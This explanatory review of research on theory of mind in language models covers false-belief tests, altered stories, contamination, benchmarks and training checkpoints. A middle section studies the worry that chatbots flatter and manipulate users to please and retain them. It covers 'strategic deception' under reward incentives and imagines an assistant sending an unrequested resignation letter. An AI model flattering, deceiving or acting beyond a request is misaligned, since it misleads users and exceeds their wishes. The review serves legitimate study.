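The model did better when the transparent-bag story ended "She loves eating", favouring popcorn by 58% to 36%. Ullman had originally reported a failure here too, but later found that an extra space in his prompt had switched the answer to chocolate. A robust ability would not depend on a typing error. But the error also shows that a single failed prompt proves little, and Ullman had tested only one model, on one story for each change.

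### The same changes on a larger scale

*Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?* (Shapira, Levy and colleagues, 2023) tested the changes more systematically. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to subtle hints from its owner. The researchers gave 15 models six sets of questions about social situations, and the results varied widely. The best model got 96% on a set about the behaviour of animated shapes, while GPT-4 got 27% on a faux pas set, less than it would have got by always giving the most common answer.

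Their main experiment applied Ullman's changes to all 40 stories from Kosinski's first version, which produced 183 examples. The models answered multiple-choice questions about what a character thinks and where the character will look. On the transfer stories, GPT-4 scored 97.5% on the originals, 83.3% when someone told the character about the move, and 68.8% when the question was about the person who had moved the object. It scored 0% both when the containers were transparent and when the object was on them instead of in them.

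An older model, davinci-002, scored 66.7% with the transparent containers and 71.4% with the objects on top. Later training may have strengthened the usual answer. These scores don't show that the older model understood transparency better, because the right answer in these altered stories is where the object really is, and a model that often names the real location would do well without taking the character's beliefs into account. GPT-4 can't have been following the rule "always name the first place", since it would then have failed every story in which someone tells the character about the move. The percentages are rough, because 73 transfer examples spread over five versions leaves about 15 for each.

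Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons for the failures. People seldom write down the obvious, so there are few stories in which someone reads a wrong label on a transparent bag and isn't fooled. A model trained on human stories will therefore predict the more surprising ending. Post-training may make this worse by training models to be cooperative, because a cooperative reader assumes that a label is in the story for a reason. Maarten Sap, a co-author, told Discover magazine that the models are "really easily tricked into using all the context". If these explanations are right, the models may have some grasp of belief, but their expectations about storytelling can override it.

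Ullman argues that a few failures can outweigh many passes. He compares the models to a machine that answers a hundred questions like 5 × 5 correctly and then fails completely on 213 × 261. He thinks it would be silly to average the results and credit the machine with 99% success at multiplication, because the failure suggests that it memorised a table. Shapira and colleagues go further and hold that a model that fails even one theory-of-mind task does not have theory of mind in general.

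That standard is too strict, because people would fail it. In Strachan and colleagues' study, people failed half of the altered stories, and nobody concludes that they have no theory of mind. Occasional errors are compatible with having an ability. GPT-4's 0% on two kinds of story is harder to explain as occasional error, since a model that was merely unreliable would sometimes get them right.

### Seeing and knowing

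Kosinski's defence was that a model might fail the transparent-container stories because it doesn't understand transparency. *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* (Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues, 2024) tested this by spelling out one step of the reasoning at a time. In a typical story, Anna finds a transparent container of ice cream labelled "jam" and is delighted. The model has to say which of the two she loves eating, so guessing would be right half the time. The researchers ran each wording of 14 such stories 20 times.

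| Wording | GPT-4 correct |
|---|---|
| The container is "transparent" | 20% |
| The container is "see-through" | 20% |
| Anyone can see inside the container | 20% |
| Anna reads the label, then looks at the container | 40% |
| Anna looks at the container and recognises what the label says | 27% |
| Anna looks at the container and visualises what is inside | 56% |
| Anna looks at the container and recognises what is inside | 90% |

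Explaining transparency made no difference, which counts against Kosinski's specific excuse. Saying that Anna looks at the container helped, but GPT-4 still did worse than chance. GPT-4 improved greatly only when the story said that she recognises the contents. The same sentence raised GPT-3.5's score from 22% to 54%, barely above chance.

Pi and colleagues conclude that the models go beyond pattern matching but miss inferences that people make without noticing. A model that could only reproduce the usual story would have kept answering "jam" whatever details the researchers added. Keller and Eisenmann (2026) interpret the result in *Understanding Large Language Models* as a gap in world knowledge, because a model that learns only from text has never seen a transparent bag and so struggles to infer what a person looking at one would see.

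This defence works only in part. GPT-4 often missed the step from "she looks at it" to "she knows what it is", which belongs to theory of mind at least as much as to physics. The Sally-Anne test also depends on the link between seeing and knowing, since Sally is wrong about the marble only because she didn't see it move. GPT-4 could infer that someone who hadn't seen something didn't know about it, but often failed to infer that someone who had seen it did. The sentence that fixed the problem says that Anna recognises the ice cream, which nearly gives away the answer.

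### What the models had already seen

Test contamination means that a model's training data included the test. Memorising the wording of particular stories, which is the simplest worry about contamination, explains little of the models' success. Kosinski used new tasks, as did Street and colleagues. In the study by Strachan and colleagues, GPT-4 did no worse on the new items than on the others, although Keller and Eisenmann repeat the criticism that its high scores there may come from memorised wording. Keller and Eisenmann also describe tests that Zhuang Chen and colleagues wrote from scratch in 2024. GPT-4 scored about ten percentage points below people on every task, but well above chance.

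Stories with new wording can still follow a familiar pattern. Shapira and colleagues compare two of Kosinski's contents stories, one about a bottle of beer labelled "wine" and the other about a hard drive of audio files labelled "video files". The two stories match almost clause by clause. The researchers also tested GPT-4 on ToMi, an older set of transfer stories. A program had generated these stories, leaving out or repeating details so that the usual answer was sometimes wrong. GPT-4 scored 87% on Kosinski's stories but only 52% on the comparable ToMi questions.

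Outsiders can't determine how much of this material the models saw, because OpenAI does not publish its training data. The company has acknowledged that GPT-4's training included test data from BIG-bench, a public collection of benchmarks that supplied one of the six sets Shapira and colleagues used. Shapira's team argues that without access to the training data, nobody can test the claim that theory of mind emerged spontaneously. Without that access, nobody can test the claim that it came from contamination either.

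Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) made this argument in *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, a letter to the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, which had published Kosinski's paper. They think developers probably trained or engineered newer models to solve theory-of-mind tasks, because the models improved so suddenly. They also suggest that models could pass the tests by recognizing patterns, since the people who wrote the training text and rated the models' answers have theory of mind themselves.

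Pang and colleagues propose using a transparent container to test for explicit training. If a model wrongly attributes a false belief to someone who can see inside, they would take that as a sign of such training. They cite an experiment on whether chimpanzees use their own experience of goggles to infer what a rival can see. Ullman had run the container test two years earlier, as had Shapira and colleagues, but the failures they found don't point to explicit training in particular, because a model could just as easily pick up the habit from ordinary stories about people who are wrong. The sudden improvement is also weak evidence of explicit training, because developers changed many things between models.

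Kosinski does not seem to have replied to the letter in print, but his true-belief controls partly answer it. A model trained to expect false beliefs should fail these controls, and ChatGPT-4 usually passed them. The control in which Mark phones John is essentially one of Ullman's changes, so by mid-2023 a newer model was passing an alteration that davinci-003 had failed. None of the controls used a transparent container, so they don't address the letter's specific challenge. Pang and colleagues also ask for tasks with "radically different patterns" from those in the published literature, and for conclusions that rest on several kinds of evidence. These requests are the more useful part of their letter, because meeting them would help regardless of which explanation is right.

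### Newer models on altered stories

Recent publications still describe language models as fragile. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) reports that their sensitivity to belief breaks down under minor changes, but its only sources for this are Ullman and Shapira and colleagues, who tested models from 2023 or earlier. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) likewise calls the performance of frontier models brittle.

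De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) ran the most direct test of newer models in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*. They wrote a new story for each of Ullman's changes, since newer models might have trained on his paper, and reported results for seven of the eight. They tested GPT-5, DeepSeek R1, Grok-3-mini, and Claude with its written reasoning switched on and off. Each story had two questions. An answer scored 1 if both it and the reasoning were right, and 0.5 if it came close or if the model corrected itself when asked why.

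| Model | Average on the other five changes | Transparent containers (transfer story) | "On" instead of "in" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, with reasoning | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok-3-mini | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Claude, without reasoning | 0.70 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the changes that made davinci-003 fail now cause few errors. When the *contents* story had a transparent box, all four reasoning models gave the right belief or came close. GPT-4 got that version right only 20% of the time in 2024. The two remaining failures are both in transfer stories where the character could see the object on returning. In the "on" version, Adu puts a flower on a chest and leaves, and Lin moves it to a suitcase. Claude's reasoning summary called this a "classic false belief task" and concluded that Adu would look on the chest.

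De Haan and colleagues don't think the model is recognising a familiar plot and giving the familiar answer, though it sounds that way. They suggest that the change seems trivial to people only because people picture the room, while a model has to infer from the text alone that a flower on a suitcase is in plain view. They also caution that a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect how it reached its answer.

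A simpler problem, the wording of the story, makes the zeros weaker evidence than they look. Ullman's version says that John looks around the room. The new one leaves that out and ends as Adu walks in, not knowing what happened while he was away. He might well head for the chest before noticing the suitcase, so "chest" is a defensible answer. The transparent version ends at the same moment. Ullman found that davinci-003 still failed when John looked carefully around the room, but de Haan and colleagues did not add that sentence for the newer models, and they report no human scores.

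The comparison between the two versions of Claude is more informative, though it rests on very few questions. In one story, Jake puts toys in a shoebox, labels it "nike shoes", and then reads the label. Without reasoning, Claude answered that Jake believes the box contains Nike shoes. When the researchers asked why, it reversed its answer and explained that Jake had packed the box. De Haan and colleagues infer that the model could already solve the problem but didn't do so reliably, and that training on reasoning improves reliability without adding a new ability. This is plausible, but a chatbot may also treat "Why?" as a hint that it was wrong. They also acknowledge that Claude with reasoning switched off is not the base model, so the comparison can't show what the base model could do.

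### Conversations

Short stories about containers are a narrow test, however much researchers alter them. FANToM, a benchmark that Hyunwoo Kim and colleagues published in 2023, uses conversations in which some speakers miss information, for example by leaving the room while the others keep talking. The model answers questions about who knows what. On the strictest measure, it passes a conversation only if it answers every question correctly. This penalises inconsistency heavily. A model that got 90% of answers right would get ten in a row right only 35% of the time, if its errors were independent.

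De Haan and colleagues reproduce scores that Kim and colleagues published in 2025. On the strictest measure, Meta's Llama 3.3 scored zero and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 11.1%, while OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview scored 44.4% and DeepSeek R1 scored 37.9%. Reasoning did not always help, since OpenAI's smaller o3-mini never scored above 2%. These models are old now, but the scores show that models could still be far from tracking beliefs consistently in conversation after short false-belief stories had become easy for them.

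The same results include a paraphrased version of ToMi, on which o1-preview got 100% of the false-belief questions right but only 36% of the true-belief ones. GPT-4o had the opposite bias, getting 38.5% of the false-belief questions right and 80.5% of the true-belief ones. If the test had included only false-belief questions, o1-preview would have appeared to master the task.

### Which form of the objection survives

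Models do more than recall stories they have seen, because recall can't explain how they pass newly written stories with matched controls, or how Claude answered every question correctly on five of the seven rewritten changes. The evidence still supports a narrower claim, that models learn how stories about mistaken people usually go and can answer from that expectation instead of from what a particular character knows. The lopsided ToMi scores are better evidence for this than the remaining failures on Ullman's changes, where the wording is open to dispute. All the models tested came out in 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may make this mistake less often.

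Passing a test also becomes weaker evidence of theory of mind as more tests are published. Ullman declined to publish a systematic set of alterations because developers could train models on it. A model might then learn enough examples to handle nearly every variation without acquiring a general way to reason about belief, and it would score the same as a model that had one. GPT-5's success against adaptive opponents in the study by Sohail and colleagues is harder to explain this way.

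Ullman also rejects Kosinski's view that researchers must either accept that models have theory of mind or give up on the tests. He argues that people judge minds by more than behaviour. Someone can ignore a recorded "have a nice day" but would be rude to ignore the same words from a person. Researchers can therefore trust a false-belief test for children, who learn from far less language than a model does, and still doubt a model that passes it. This position is reasonable, but it means that no behavioural score alone could convince a sceptic like Ullman, who would also need evidence about how the model produces its answers.

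## The case that chatbots use what they infer to please and keep users, and the case against it

The worry that chatbots use what they infer about users to please them and keep them talking sounds like a single claim, but it consists of four:

1. The model infers what the user believes, feels and wants.
2. Those inferences affect which reply it gives.
3. Training or business incentives favour replies that leave users comfortable and likely to return.
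4. The replies change what users believe or do.

The argument requires all four claims to be true of the same chatbot. If each claim has an 80% chance of being true, assuming the ones before it are, the chance that all four are true is about 41%.

### A question about a friend

Suppose Nadia tells a chatbot that she texted her friend Tom an hour before his birthday dinner to say she was too exhausted to come, and that he hasn't replied. She says she feels terrible, but that Tom always makes everything about himself, and she asks whether she was wrong.

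A chatbot could reply that she was looking after herself, that a real friend would understand, and that Tom's silence is unfair. Or it could reply that exhaustion is a good reason to miss a dinner, but that cancelling on his birthday at such short notice probably hurt him, and that she should ring him and apologise.

People worry that the model infers that Nadia feels guilty and would like to hear that Tom is at fault, and gives the first reply for that reason. She never rings Tom, but she gives the reply a thumbs-up and comes back with her next problem, so similar replies score better in the developer's data.

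The more honest reply also depends on understanding both Nadia and Tom. It mentions her exhaustion first because someone who already feels guilty may stop reading if the answer opens with blame. So a chatbot can understand its users without flattering them.

### Who makes the argument

Kosinski ended his paper on false-belief tasks by warning that machines that can track mental states will be better at giving advice and calming conflicts, but also at "deceit, manipulation, and psychological abuse". Interviewed by Dolan (2025) for *Stanford scientist discovers that AI has developed an uncanny human-like ability*, he extended his argument about text prediction to the personality and emotions of the people who write the text.

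Kosinski went further in *Har vi allerede bevidst AI?*, an episode of the Danish podcast Techtopia. He said that once someone starts talking to a model, it can judge their intimate traits "like a skilled psychologist" and adjust its words "to be most influential". He compared this with Cambridge Analytica, the company that used Facebook data to profile American voters. By his account, the company had a personality profile of every voter but only a few hundred different messages to send them, whereas a chatbot can have a different conversation with each one. These claims are about what models can do, and his experiments, which used characters in stories, don't show that a chatbot makes such inferences about its users or acts on them.

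*I interviewed the 'Godfather of AI' in 1983* (Wright, 2026) describes a larger danger, that AIs might end up "coming to understand us better than we understand them" and compete with people for influence. That is more speculative because it requires AIs to pursue influence for themselves, while the four claims could be true even if Nadia's chatbot had no aims of its own.

*LLM Theory of Mind and Alignment* (Street, 2024) gives the most detailed account of how chatbots might use theory of mind on their users. Winnie Street, a Google researcher who also led the study on nested beliefs, separates two kinds of adaptation. A chatbot might change its tone, for instance by being gentler with someone who seems distressed, or its content, by leaving out what the user seems to know already. Both can help, but users can't see what the chatbot left out, so they can't easily challenge it.

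Street's main worry about pleasing users is that what they want now may conflict with their longer-term goals. Her example is someone who wants to vote for the candidate who would do most for their community but prefers answers that don't challenge their political biases. A model that predicts how each answer will make this person feel can easily give the pleasant one. Street thinks preference training may already reinforce this behavior. She also points out that feelings pass quickly, so a system that adapts to them may soon no longer match what the person wants. For example, someone who wants comfort tonight may wish next week that they had been given advice.

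Street also expects apparent empathy to lead some users to confide more in the chatbot and depend on it. If they then spend less time with other people, they have fewer sources of information and are easier to mislead. But she presents these as possible risks, and her first recommendation is to find out whether models adapt to users' mental states at all.

*Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) reviews research on persuasion by language models and lists more than a dozen features that could make the models persuasive. Theory of mind is only one of them. A chatbot can also ask questions, store the answers and hold back an argument until it knows enough to present it well. Its politeness and the large number of conversations may build trust.

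Jones and Bergen describe the incentives more specifically than Street does. Developers want to reward helpful replies, but raters may reward replies that *seem* helpful because they are friendly or likeable. Jones and Bergen consider this doubly harmful, because the training fails to make the model more helpful and also makes it better at convincing users that it has helped them. Commercial pressure could add to the problem, since a company that earns money from advertising or customer retention has a reason to train for clicks, sales or return visits.

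### Influence, persuasion and manipulation

A chatbot can change someone's mind without manipulating them, though critics often call flattery manipulation. Jones and Bergen define a series of terms, from broad to narrow, that help distinguish manipulation from other kinds of influence.

| Term | Meaning | What it might look like with Nadia |
|---|---|---|
| Influence | Changing someone's beliefs or behaviour | Any reply that affects whether she rings Tom |
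| Persuasion | Influence through the person's own thinking, which they could in principle resist | A reply that gives her a view of the quarrel, which she may reject |
| Rational persuasion | Open persuasion by reasons and evidence | Pointing out that an hour is short notice for a birthday dinner |
| Manipulation | Hidden persuasion that exploits a weakness in how the person decides | Using her guilt to make her accept a flattering account without thinking it over |
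| Deception | Manipulation that produces a false belief | Leading her to believe that Tom isn't hurt when he is |

Persuasion can be rational or manipulative, and Jones and Bergen admit that there may be no sharp line between the two. A reply can be entirely true and still mislead by including only the facts that favour Nadia. Jones and Bergen cite a test from Susser and colleagues, who hold that rationally persuaded people understand why they changed their minds and stand by the change, while manipulated people feel "played". If Nadia would stop trusting the chatbot's verdict on Tom after learning that it took her side because users rate agreement highly, the reply was closer to manipulation than to advice.

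None of these definitions requires the model to intend anything. That avoids an argument about whether language models have intentions, but it also means an unintended mistake can count as deception. Jones and Bergen therefore add a narrower term, strategic deception, for cases where a system can give true answers but gives misleading ones when its rewards or instructions favour them. Researchers can test for this by changing the rewards or instructions and checking whether the answers change.

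The developer's intent is a separate matter. Jones and Bergen distinguish misuse, where someone sets out to cause harm with a model, from misalignment, where harm results although the user intended none. A scammer who uses a chatbot to win a victim's trust is misusing it. If raters liked warm replies, Nadia's flattering answer is a side effect of training. A company that trains a chatbot for return visits falls somewhere in between, because it wants users to come back but may not know or care that flattery brings them back.

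An article from Toronto Metropolitan University (2026) argues that persuasion is "often the point" of technology rather than a side effect, since someone designs every interface and notification to affect behaviour. It also notes that people welcome some of this influence, such as reminders to take medication. The argument fits notifications, which designers write, better than it fits chatbot replies, since no person writes the reply to Nadia.

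Jones and Bergen describe three ways a model could come to give a reply like that. The model might have learned to reassure people from its pretraining text, which presumably includes many examples of supportive friends. Post-training might have rewarded reassurance. Or the company might have told the model to be a warm companion, in instructions that Nadia can't see. The remedy depends on the cause, because a developer who discovers an unwanted side effect has a reason to fix it, but one who profits from the flattery may need outside pressure.

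### Reasons to doubt it

A chatbot may flatter all users alike. If most people like reassurance, training can make a model reassuring without teaching it anything about the person it is talking to. In discussing theory-of-mind tests, Pang and colleagues cite Morgan's Canon, a rule from animal research that behaviour should be explained by simpler mental processes where possible. The same caution applies to flattery, though Pang and colleagues concede that the rule may lack justification.

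As an invented example, suppose 75% of the people who ask a question like Nadia's want reassurance and 25% want candour. Each person approves of the kind of reply they want 80% of the time and of the other kind 40% of the time. A model that is always candid gets approval 50% of the time, one with a habit of always reassuring gets 70%, and one that always knows which kind each person wants gets 80%. The habit therefore achieves two-thirds of the possible gain over constant candour, without any user model. A model that guessed what each user wanted would beat the habit only if it guessed right more than 75% of the time. In this example, a good user model still earns more reward in training than the habit does, but only a little more.

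This objection is strong because the usual signs of flattery fit both explanations. A model only has to know which side Nadia is on to agree with her, and she says so. If Tom wrote in with his version, a model that flatters out of habit would side with him, and so would one that works out what he wants to hear. The two explanations predict different responses when the facts of the quarrel stay the same and only the signs of what Nadia wants to hear change. If habit explains all of the flattery, chatbots may still do harm, but theory of mind has little to do with it.

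Another objection is that tailoring a message to a person may add little to its effect. Political campaigns and advertisers have long tailored messages to people's age, politics or personality, and Jones and Bergen cite studies that found this gave only a limited advantage. They also consider the possibility that language models might make almost no difference to persuasion overall, because people are already good at persuading or because opposing messages cancel out.

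The argument that opposing messages cancel out applies better to elections than to private conversations, since Nadia hears no opposing message unless she asks someone else. The evidence on tailoring doesn't closely match her case either, because a campaign usually sends a fixed message to a group, while a chatbot can respond to each thing she says. Reassurance may also need less persuasive force than an advertisement because it confirms what she already half believes. But this also weakens the concern, because if Nadia had more or less decided not to apologise, the reply may have changed very little.

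The remaining objection is that good teachers and doctors make the same inferences. A teacher has to know what a pupil has misunderstood, and a doctor has to judge how much bad news a patient can take in at once. Street gives the example of a user who asks a chatbot, "Help me file my tax return." The user might want to find a tax adviser, fill in the form, or learn how tax returns work, and a chatbot is more useful if it can tell which. A chatbot that guesses badly could be dangerous, especially if it can act for the user. Street imagines an assistant that takes a complaint about a boss as a request to send a resignation letter.

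Kosinski told Techtopia that the same skill could also give every child a patient private tutor and offer therapy to people who can't afford a therapist or live where therapists are scarce. Street suggests that a chatbot could advise a user not to hold a grudge against a friend who accidentally left them off an invitation list, or could refuse a request if it recognises that the user means harm. Street and colleagues propose that autistic people could use such models to practise social skills. They want randomised trials first, because gains in social skills training don't always carry over to daily life. They also worry that people might come to rely on AI instead of other people.

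These uses are a good reason not to treat user modelling itself as the problem, but they don't show that chatbots will use it well. Street notes that among children, ringleader bullies tend to have better theory of mind than their victims, so understanding people doesn't guarantee kindness. A doctor who flatters patients risks her reputation and has to see them again. Jones and Bergen point out that language models don't face the social, emotional and reputational consequences that discourage people from deceiving each other. Their developers face some of them, but probably only if users notice.

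### What evidence would test each claim

| Claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| The model infers what the user believes, feels and wants | When asked, it correctly identifies things the user only hinted at, or a probe reads them from its internal activity | Its inferences are no better than a guess based on the topic |
| The inferences affect the reply | Changing the inference by steering, with the same message, changes how much the model flatters | It flatters to the same degree whatever it has inferred |
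| Incentives favour comforting replies | Raters prefer reassurance to better advice, and flattery increases during preference training | Raters mark flattery down, or it is just as common before preference training |
| The replies change beliefs or behaviour | People assigned at random to a flattering chatbot become surer that they were right, or apologise less often | They think and act like people who used a candid one |

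Frequent return visits are weak evidence that a chatbot uses what it infers to keep users, because people may return because its advice worked. Comparing users of a flattering chatbot with users of a candid one would show whether flattery matters, but not whether the chatbot's inferences about users do. To test that, researchers would need a third group, who receive equally flattering replies that don't draw on those inferences. If those replies pleased and kept users just as well, the inferences would add nothing to the chatbot's influence.

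## When in training belief tracking appears, and what language alone can teach

The argument over false-belief stories matters for both disputes because a chatbot can respond to what someone believes only if it can work out what that is. In *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?*, Trott, Jones and colleagues (2022) take a position between Kosinski's and the sceptics'. They conclude from a comparison of GPT-3 with human readers that a model can learn some, but not all, of people's sensitivity to beliefs from the statistics of language, meaning which words tend to appear with which others. In 2026, other researchers gave the same stories to models saved partway through training, which shows when the sensitivity appears.

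### GPT-3 and human readers

Trott and colleagues wanted to know whether a child could learn to reason about beliefs from language alone, or also needs an inborn capacity or other kinds of experience. A language model can help answer this because anything it learns about beliefs must come from text.

The 192 passages come from twelve new stories. In one, Sean puts a book in a box, and Anna moves it to a basket. In the true-belief version, Sean watches her move it and then goes to the kitchen. In the false-belief version, he is already in the kitchen when she moves it. Because he leaves the room in both versions, a model can't pass by assuming that anyone who leaves has a false belief. The last line has either an explicit cue to his belief ("thinks") or an implicit one ("goes to get").

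Each passage gets a log-odds score, which is above zero when the model favours the original location, here the box. Suppose a model gives "box" a probability of 0.40 and "basket" 0.20 when Sean was away, and 0.30 and 0.20 when he watched. The scores are log₂(0.40 / 0.20) = 1 and log₂(0.30 / 0.20) ≈ 0.58. Both favour the box, which is the correct answer only when Sean was away. But the score is 0.42 lower when Sean knew about the move, which is the right direction. The researchers call a model sensitive to what a character knows if its scores reliably change in this way, so a sensitive model can still get half the answers wrong.

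GPT-3 was sensitive to characters' beliefs and answered correctly on 74.5% of the passages. People answered correctly 82.7% of the time, counting true-belief and false-belief passages together, but that figure depends on which participants are included. Trott and colleagues recruited 1,156 people online, gave each one passage, and kept 613. They excluded 513 for getting at least one of two simple questions wrong about where the object was at the start and at the end. If they had kept everyone who named one of the two places, people would have scored 73.1%, slightly below GPT-3. The exclusions are reasonable, since most of the wrong answers to the simple questions named neither place, which suggests that those people weren't paying attention.

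The better evidence for a gap comes from statistical predictions of people's answers. Predictions based on GPT-3's score for a passage improved a great deal when they also took into account whether Sean saw the move. This wouldn't have helped if people relied only on patterns that GPT-3 had also learned, so they were using something that GPT-3 lacked. Trott and colleagues suggest that people connect language to innate capacities, or to physical and social experience.

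However, a larger model than GPT-3 might learn more from the same text, so the gap doesn't show that language is insufficient. The 74.5% also overstates what GPT-3 learned from pretraining, because OpenAI had trained this version further to follow instructions. When the researchers let the models produce any next word, this version scored 73.4% and a base model of about the same size scored 60.4%. The smallest models did no better than chance.

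Trott and colleagues estimate that a child has heard 30 to 110 million words by age ten, while GPT-3 had processed more than 200 billion. So even if GPT-3 had matched people perfectly, that would not show that children could learn the same thing from the language they hear.

### Forty-one open models

Outsiders can't check what GPT-3 was trained on, and OpenAI has since withdrawn the version that Trott's team used. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* therefore repeats the test on 41 models from five families that anyone can download and run. Fourteen were reliably sensitive to what the character knew. The average score was 56.4%, and the best was 74.5%, the same as GPT-3's. As with GPT-3, no model's scores fully accounted for people's answers.

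Probably more than fourteen of the models have this sensitivity. The researchers used only twelve stories and a strict correction for running 41 tests, so a weak effect in one model would be easy to miss. The effect was clear when they analysed all the models together.

Larger models scored higher, by about eight percentage points for each tenfold increase in the number of parameters. Once the researchers took size into account, neither the amount of training text nor instruction training reliably predicted the score. But the best scores came from versions of OLMo 2 with 13 billion parameters, while seven models tested separately, most with about 70 billion parameters, scored between 57.8% and 73.4%.

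The sample leaves out the most capable commercial models. They might well do better, but they are less useful for this question because their training is undisclosed.

### Grammar comes long before beliefs

OLMo 2's developers publish its training data and checkpoints, so researchers can see what the model was trained on and when. Kouwenhoven and colleagues searched the data for Trott's passages. They found links to the project's web pages in an index of the crawled web, but the crawler had not captured the passages. None of the passages appeared word for word in the post-training data either. This largely rules out memorisation of these particular stories, but the model could still have been trained on other Sally-Anne stories, which these passages closely resemble.

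To find out when OLMo 2 learned about beliefs, Kouwenhoven and colleagues compared its false-belief scores with its scores on a grammar test, BLiMP. Each BLiMP item is a pair of sentences, only one of which is acceptable, and a model passes if it gives that sentence the higher probability. OLMo 2 got more than 80% of the pairs right after seeing 0.05% of its training text, but it did not score above chance on the false-belief task until it had seen 12.5%.

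The size of the gap is uncertain because the paper's appendix gives looser figures. It puts the grammar milestone within the first 25 billion tokens and steady above-chance performance on beliefs at 300 billion or more, so the gap might be only twelvefold. But grammar clearly came first, even though it had to reach 80% while belief tracking only had to beat chance. The grammar score then stayed steady for the rest of training, whereas the false-belief scores went up and down.

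This fits the idea that a model needs grammar before it can follow a story about beliefs, as may be true of children. It isn't strong evidence for that idea, because many skills presumably appear after grammar without depending on it. But good grammar is not enough, since OLMo 2 had it for a long stretch of training while its answers about beliefs were no better than guesses.

### Why "thinks" changes the answer

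Kouwenhoven and colleagues also tested how the last sentence of the story affects the answers of 17 models, including OLMo 2. The table gives the scores of the two largest OLMo 2 models at the end of pretraining, before post-training. Each percentage comes from 48 passages.

| What the character knows | Last sentence | 13B correct | 32B correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| False belief | "goes to get" | 54% | 83% |
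| False belief | "thinks" | 94% | 98% |
| True belief | "goes to get" | 90% | 75% |
| True belief | "thinks" | 19% | 35% |

The true-belief rows show that "thinks" mostly makes the models favour the original location, whatever the character saw. With "thinks", the 13B model chose the original location in 94% of the false-belief passages, where it was right, and in 81% of the true-belief ones, where it was wrong. The two false-belief rows alone therefore don't show that the models understand beliefs best when the question mentions them.

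The likely reason is how people use "thinks". Kouwenhoven and colleagues compare "Alex thinks that Bo went to the store" with "Alex knows that Bo went to the store". A speaker who was sure Bo had gone would normally choose "knows", so "thinks" hints that Bo may not have gone. Linguists call this hint an anti-presupposition. In text, "thinks" therefore often introduces false or doubtful claims, and a model that learns this pattern will tend to complete "Sean thinks the book is in the…" with the place where the book isn't.

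In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, the verb "thinks" multiplied the odds that a person would name the original location by about 2.8, and the effect in the typical model was nearly the same size. But what the character had seen affected people's answers more than it affected any model's. The statistics of language could therefore explain how people respond to "thinks", but in these models they don't fully explain how people respond to what a character has seen. This is the most precise evidence for the middle view because it separates the two effects.

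Kouwenhoven and colleagues conclude that larger models do better on false beliefs and worse on true ones. Their figures also allow a more favourable reading, in which sensitivity to what the character saw grows with model size. This sensitivity can be measured by how much more often a model names the original location when the character has a false belief than when the character has a true one. A model whose answers don't depend on what the character saw scores zero, however strongly it favours one location. Averaged over the two endings, the difference is 3 percentage points for the 1B model, 15 for the 7B, 28 for the 13B and 46 for the 32B, compared with about 65 for people. The larger models are also more biased towards the original location, which is why their true-belief scores fall.

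The same calculation shows that the two largest models' answers depend more on what the character saw when the story doesn't mention thinking, so the implicit cue, "goes to get", is the better test for them. For the 13B model, the difference is 44 points with "goes to get" and 13 with "thinks". For the 7B model, it is 4 points with "goes to get" and 25 with "thinks", because after "goes to get" the model almost always names the new location.

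### Steering a model with a "think" vector

Kouwenhoven and colleagues then looked for the verb's effect in a model's internal activity. They used the 7B version of OLMo 2 after post-training because its answers depended so heavily on the ending. They took pairs of passages that were identical except for the ending, recorded the activity at the last token, and subtracted the activity for "goes to get" from the activity for "thinks" to get what they call a think vector. They tested each story with a vector computed from the other eleven, so that it carried no details of that story. They then added or subtracted the vector as the model ran. This had the most effect in layers 10 to 12.

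| Story and ending | Adding the vector | Subtracting the vector |
|---|---|---|
| False belief, "goes to get" | accuracy rises | accuracy falls |
| False belief, "thinks" | accuracy falls | accuracy falls |
| True belief, "goes to get" | accuracy falls | accuracy rises |
| True belief, "thinks" | little change | accuracy rises |

Subtracting the vector raised accuracy on both kinds of true-belief passage, as expected if the vector pushes answers towards the original location. A push that merely disrupted the model would be unlikely to raise accuracy. But adding the vector to false-belief passages that already ended with "thinks" lowered accuracy, which this explanation doesn't predict, since the original location was the right answer. Kouwenhoven and colleagues suggest that the extra push was redundant and therefore disruptive.

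It is less clear what the vector represents. Besides differing in whether they mention a belief, the endings differ in wording. One has a verb of motion and "from the", while the other has "in the", and the vector might partly carry that difference. The experiment also covers only one model, and Kouwenhoven and colleagues did not check whether steering changed its answers to plain factual questions about the story. The experiment supports the claim that the wording of the last sentence drives the answer through the model's internal activity, but it doesn't show that the model represents Sean's belief.

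### Size, text and keeping track of the scene

Rivière and colleagues asked whether belief tracking depends more on a model's size or on how much text it was trained on. They compared OLMo 2 with Pythia, an older open family from the research group EleutherAI. Pythia's 12B model is nearly as large as OLMo 2's 13B but was pretrained on about 300 billion tokens, compared with 5 trillion. All the Pythia models stayed at chance, as did the 1B version of OLMo 2, although it was trained on 4 trillion tokens. Only the 7B and 13B versions of OLMo 2 improved, and only late in pretraining.

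A model therefore seems to need both size and a lot of text. This fits the timing Kouwenhoven and colleagues report, because 12.5% of the 7B model's training text is nearly 500 billion tokens, more than Pythia was trained on in total. The two model families also differ in the content of their training text and in other details, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the amount of text. The improvement in OLMo 2's scores during training is better evidence that the amount matters.

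The 13B figures in this study differ greatly from those in the table above, mainly because Rivière and colleagues averaged over checkpoints from the whole of pretraining, many of them early, while Kouwenhoven and colleagues used only the last one. For false beliefs, Rivière and colleagues report 67.5% with "thinks" and 29.5% with "goes to get", while Kouwenhoven and colleagues report 94% and 54%. For true beliefs, the figures are 50.3% and 78.1%, compared with 19% and 90%. Rivière and colleagues also note that by the final checkpoint the model was slightly above chance on false beliefs with "goes to get", which agrees with the 54%.

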